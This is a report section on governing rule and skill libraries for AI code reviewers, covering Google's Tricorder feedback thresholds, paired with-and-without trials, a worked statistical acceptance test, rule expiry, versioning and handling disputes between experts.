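In these experiments a computer could check the answers. A judgement about a kernel design or a research paper can rarely be checked this way, so a specialist has to correct the draft. There seems to be no published experiment on whether specialists are faster or better at correcting drafts than at writing rules themselves. Mason's hopes for the kernel guides and K-Dense's habit of correcting drafts by hand therefore rest on experience rather than measurement.

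MYCIN's and XCON's experts found errors more easily when they could criticise the program's answer to a particular case. But a specialist who reads a fluent draft of rules without any cases may simply agree with it, and will find it especially hard to notice what it leaves out. A fair experiment would have one group correct drafts and another write rules from scratch in the same amount of time, then test both sets of rules on new cases.

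### Where the comparison misleads and where it holds

The best argument against comparing rule libraries with expert systems is that current models can still do the work without the rules. XCON could not have configured a single order without its rules. Khatri's agents completed about as many tasks without AGENTS.md as with it, and Claude Opus 4.8, given only general instructions, wrote better reviews than well-paid experts. These models have already learned most of the field, so written rules are optional advice. They can find a folder that has moved, or apply a lock rule to a function that the rule doesn't name. On this view, which resembles Lenat's, the old failures came from giving a program nothing but rules.

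People still maintain rules much as they did for expert systems, which supports the comparison. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 projects, whose instruction files more than tripled in length on average over their lifetimes. People were less likely to delete older instructions. In a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, 78% said they had changed rules to correct an AI's mistakes, usually by adding a prohibition. McDermott corrected the expert system XCON similarly, by copying a rule and adding a condition.

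Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. Tidying them by hand removed 32% of the text, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks. XCON likewise grew again soon after its first rewrite. Hospital alerts, EasyList and public skills are further evidence that rule sets keep growing, because people add rules readily and seldom have a reason to remove them. The kernel guides also mostly lack owners and tests.

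The two arguments apply to different rules. The evidence that models can manage without rules mostly concerns things they already know or can check, such as how to write a review or where a folder has been moved. A community has more reason to share what a model can't know, as Gushchin advised. A mistake in general advice may have no effect, because the model didn't need the advice. But when a rule describes a convention that nobody has written down elsewhere, the model can't check it, and a mistake will probably end up in the review.

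## Governance practices and the failures they address

Before language models could review code, Google found a way for many teams to contribute automatic checks without overwhelming developers with useless comments. Its platform, Tricorder, runs conventional programs called analyzers on each proposed change and posts their findings in the code review. No single team knew enough about all of Google's languages and libraries to write every check, so Tricorder accepted analyzers from across the company (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, *Tricorder*, 2015).

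### Tricorder's threshold

In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues call a report an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it. A mistaken warning that still leads to clearer code therefore doesn't count against an analyzer, but a correct one that nobody understands does. For example, about once a week someone complained that a check on text formatting was wrong. The check was right every time, but developers didn't realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the message and the complaints stopped.

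Every Tricorder comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix", and authors can apply a suggested correction. From these clicks Google calculates a rate for each analyzer:

```
not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks
                  / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)
```

An analyzer with 12 "Not useful" clicks, 80 "Please fix" clicks and 8 applied corrections has a "Not useful" rate of 12%. In 2015, the Tricorder team put an analyzer on probation if its rate reached 10%, and its author had to show progress. The team could turn off an analyzer immediately if its rate was above 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling analyzers above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to disable one permanently. One of the platform's developers had chosen the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily".

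The overall rate was typically about 5% in late 2014. By January 2018, teams outside Tricorder had contributed 125 of its 146 analyzers, and reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. This is good evidence that an open set of checks can grow without losing its users, although Google had no comparison group without the threshold. Only two or three people maintained the platform in 2015, not counting the people who wrote the analyzers.

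The button can't reveal a missed bug, and developers who ignore a bad comment may not bother to click. Counting how often each rule is used, as hospitals do with alerts, would help with rules that stop firing. But the rule an AI reviewer cites in a comment may not be what prompted the comment. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, followed 464 rules for an AI reviewer at GA technologies, a Japanese property company. Over 65 days the reviewer cited 259 of them, but only 94 led to a recorded code change. Many comments cited a rule but contained no request.

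ByteDance judged its AI reviewer by developers' later edits as well as their clicks, measuring how often they changed a line the reviewer had flagged (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *BitsAI-CR*). The team considered removing a rule if its comments were usually correct but developers seldom acted on them. For Go code, developers changed about 20% of flagged lines before the team began removing rules, and 26.7% about a month later. Removing the rules with the lowest rates left developers with fewer comments to ignore, but it also raised the average automatically, so some of the rise would have occurred even if the remaining comments were no better.

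### Owners, reasons and sources

A threshold is of little use if nobody will fix the rule. When someone clicks "Not useful", Tricorder files a bug report with the team that owns the analyzer, and Google may disable an analyzer whose owners don't fix these bugs. In 2014 an analyzer for documentation comments came off probation, then began to annoy developers again after a faulty change. Its author used the bug reports and click records to find the cause, but the fix took about nine weeks to reach users.

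Sadowski and colleagues credit pride in the work, combined with the threat of removal, for keeping authors motivated. They observed this at one company, where owners are paid. Volunteers can leave, so a public library also needs a rule for abandoned files, such as disabling a file if its owner doesn't answer and nobody takes it over. Tabba's proposal to name an owner for each kernel guide would at least show which guides need one.

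Owners also need to know why a rule exists. GA technologies' system extracts rules from old review comments and links each rule to the original discussion. Asada and colleagues took 12 rules and compared the 56 clauses that later reviews had relied on with their sources. Only two were explicit in the source, 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and 16 had no counterpart that the researchers could find.

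In one of the original discussions, a reviewer only asked a colleague to set a minimum and maximum length for a list. The extracted rule added a reason, that an unlimited list could make a service slow or unavailable. Two months later, the AI reviewer used that reason to object to different code, and the record shows a fix. The addition may well have been an improvement, but without the link to the original discussion, an owner would have assumed that the reviewer had given that reason.

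Asada and colleagues also tested whether the original comment could replace the rule. On ten constructed changes with a problem to report, the AI reviewer found the problem in three without help, eight with the original comment and ten with the extracted rule. On five changes where the rule's exception applied, it called for the wrong correction four times with the comment and twice with the rule. The test covered only five rules, and the differences between comment and rule could be due to chance. Keeping both still makes sense, since the rule can state exceptions and the comment lets people check them. Storing a link to the comment takes almost no effort, but comparing the rule with the comment takes an expert's time.

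### Trials with and without a rule

The simplest trial comes before anyone writes the rule. GA technologies gives a model the old code change without the human reviewer's comment, and drafts a rule only if the model fails to make the same point in three attempts. The model failed on 627 of 974 comments, which suggests that rules for the rest, about a third, would have been redundant. This filter keeps the rule library smaller, but it doesn't show whether a problem will come up again.

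A community can test a rule by running the same model on the same work with and without it. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the chip company NVIDIA that does this for skills. Across 947 pairs of runs, skills raised the average score for correct and completed work by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A broader score rose by 0.21, but it partly measured whether the agent had opened the skill, which an agent without the skill can't do.

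Other trials have found much less benefit. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills, each on ten tasks with four combinations of agent and model. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no clear effect. With 98 skills and the usual 5% threshold, as many as five of the six significant results could be due to chance. The two largest effects are probably real, because one skill gained and another lost about 17 points on average, each in the same direction under all four combinations.

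*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) also reports only a small average gain for each model over 607 tasks. Such results are a reason to test a skill before adopting it, but a skill that shows no clear benefit on ten tasks may still be useful.

Trials can also show what to keep. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a skill that teaches agents a command's new name. Without the skill, agents kept using the old name. If the skill made no other useful difference, its owner could cut it to one sentence giving the new name.

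Regression cases, like those the thyroid laboratories stored with each rule, catch changes that break earlier judgements. NVIDIA's system can rerun its trials whenever a skill or the model changes. Comparing the new model with and without the skill matters because Kevin and colleagues found that scores can rise with a better model while the skill's contribution shrinks. Skills that make up for a model's weaknesses are the first to suspect, because Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents* (2026) suggests that they lose value as models improve, while skills that record a team's own procedures last longer.

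The number of test runs grows quickly. Testing 50 skills with two agents, on ten cases each and with three attempts per case, takes up to 6,000 runs, half of them without the skill. People also have to supply the right answers, and some rules don't have any that a program can check. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of rules for coding tools, excluded 167 rules, including subjective instructions for code review, from its measurements for this reason.

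### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a contributor proposes a rule about kernel locks. The maintainers collect 200 past patches, 50 with locking bugs found later and 150 with no known bug. They run the same AI reviewer on every patch, both with and without the rule, and an expert checks the reports. The numbers here are invented.

| Result for each patch | Known bug reported (50 patches) | False positive (150 patches) |
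|---|---|---|
| Both with and without the rule | 18 | 9 |
| Only with the rule | 11 | 9 |
| Only without the rule | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 19 | 129 |

With the rule, the reviewer finds 29 bugs instead of 20 and wrongly flags 18 sound patches instead of 12. Finding nine more bugs looks worth the six extra false positives.

The maintainers can check whether the gain could be luck with the exact McNemar test, which *SkillCenter* (2026) uses for skills. The test considers only the patches where the result changed. If the rule made no difference, each of the 13 changed bug results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would happen about 2% of the time. For false positives, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time, so the increase may be chance.

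But a quarter of the test patches contained a locking bug, and in ordinary work the share might be one in 50. Of the next 1,000 patches, 20 would then have such a bug, leaving 980 sound ones. In the test, the rule found an extra 18% of the bugs and added false positives to 4% of the sound patches. At those rates it would catch three or four more bugs and produce about 39 more false positives, or roughly 11 for each extra bug.

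The maintainers should therefore send the rule back. The number of false positives it adds is still uncertain, with an approximate 95% range from slightly below zero to 8.5% of sound patches. Sound patches are easy to find, and testing 600 of them would cut that range roughly in half. Meanwhile, the contributor can read the nine new false reports. If most of them concern helper functions whose callers already hold the lock, the rule needs an exception for that case.

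The maintainers should test the revised rule on different patches, because the contributor has now fitted it to the old ones. They should also repeat each run and prefer bugs from after the model's training, since its training data may include the fixes for older ones. Even then, if they tested 100 useless rules, two or three could appear to help by chance.

### Expiry and scheduled review

A rule can pass every test and become wrong later. This happened with AutoCommenter, Google's AI reviewer that checks code against the company's written best practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) reports that complaints arrived within days of its release to about 3,000 volunteers. Many concerned one piece of advice on Python imports. Google had updated the advice after a change in Python, but the model had learned from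 older reviews. Retraining the model would have been slow, so the team added a filter to suppress the outdated comments.

In a later review, fifteen developers rated about 370 of AutoCommenter's comments, and the team identified 17 best practices that produced comments people couldn't act on. Complaints alone had not made these problems clear. Leaving out the 17 practices raised the share of useful comments from 54% to 66%, according to the original users' feedback. The team calculated this from the same comments it had used to choose the 17, so the gain on new comments might have been smaller.

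Medicine has better figures on how quickly expert advice goes out of date. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) examined 17 American guidelines, estimated that half were out of date after 5.8 years, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (Martínez García et al., 2014) found that about one in five individual recommendations was out of date after three years. These studies support regular review, but neither tested whether a fixed schedule produces better guidelines.

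Three years would be far too long to wait before reviewing a rule about fast-changing code. Owners should review a rule when the thing it describes changes, such as when a new version of Python comes out, and use the date as a fallback. Expiry should prompt a review rather than automatic deletion, because some of EasyList's most productive rules were also among its oldest. Each review takes an expert's time even when nothing has changed.

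### Versions and checks before publication

Most projects that copied a public skill had missed later updates, along with any corrections they contained. Red Hat recommends treating skills like other software, with version numbers, reviewed changes and a way to return to an earlier version. One method is a Git submodule, which links a project to an exact version of a library instead of copying its files. The project can then test a newer version before switching to it. This prevents unexpected changes but also delays urgent corrections, so a library needs some way to warn users that a version contains a harmful rule.

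If each review also recorded the versions of the rules it used, a maintainer who corrected a rule could find the reviews that the old version might have spoiled. Journals would have particular reason to want these records. Red Hat bases its advice on experience and doesn't measure how many errors versioning prevents.

Checks before publication address broken, duplicate and malicious files. Liang and colleagues remove duplicates from their repository, have a model grade each skill, and run any code in an isolated environment. On 200 skills, the model's grades agreed very closely with those of three human annotators. But people and models may agree that a skill looks good without knowing whether it works. In NVIDIA's study, 94.5% of 145 skills passed a format check and 86.2% passed a model's assessment of the text, yet the two sets of scores were almost unrelated.

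Automatic scanners can also miss what they seem designed to detect. Kassis and colleagues use one that flagged 301 pairs of skills in their library as complementary, but none of them was among the 20 pairs with the most similar descriptions, which an agent might be most likely to confuse. Liang and colleagues likewise warn that their safety grade is no substitute for a proper security check.

Checking contributors is harder to automate. An account's history may help expose a malicious stranger, but it doesn't show that the person understands kernel locks. The library therefore needs approval from someone who understands them.

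The practices differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Practice | Main failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback with a removal threshold | Useless comments | Measured at Google and ByteDance, without control groups |
| Trials with and without a rule | Rules that do nothing or cause harm | Measured in paired comparisons |
| Regression cases | A change that spoils earlier judgements | Years of use in laboratories, but little measurement for AI reviewers |
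| Recorded reasons and sources | Lost context and invented justifications | One small experiment |
| Scheduled review | Advice that becomes outdated | Measured rates of ageing, but not the benefit of a schedule |
| Named owners | Errors that nobody fixes | Recommended from experience |
| Versioning | Copies that miss corrections | Recommended from experience |
| Checks before publication | Broken or malicious files | Graders agree with people, but the effect on reviews is unmeasured |

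### When experts disagree

None of these practices creates more experts or guarantees that a model will follow a correct rule. They also can't settle disagreements about what good work is. If specialists dispute the right answer to a regression case, a test that stores one of their verdicts measures only agreement with that verdict.

AutoCommenter's advice against putting configuration flags in shared code led to a dispute of this kind. The flags can cause trouble, but some shared code is meant to be configured, and reviewers don't enforce the advice in old code. Better detection wouldn't resolve the dispute, because both sides can see the flag and disagree about whether the advice should apply.

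Google made disputed checks in Tricorder optional and let each project decide whether to use them. It didn't let individuals choose, because developers had given up on tools after seeing their teammates add the same problems they were removing. By 2018, Tricorder had about 70 optional analyses, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. This approach works well when projects can follow different conventions without harming each other.

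When people dispute a rule, the community could first ask each side for real examples and its verdict on each. If both sides agree on the verdicts, the dispute is about wording, and a better exception to the rule may end it. If they disagree, the community should label the rule as contested in the library and record both positions. The AI reviewer can then report a fact, such as that the authors did not register their analysis in advance, and let a person judge how much it matters.

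The final decision should belong to whoever is already accountable for the result. For a kernel patch that is the subsystem's maintainer, and for a paper it is the journal's editor. The owner of a rule file shouldn't gain that power just because every reviewer reads what they write. A drawback of local decisions is that one journal could accept a paper that another rejects for its choice of method, though this already happens with human reviewers.
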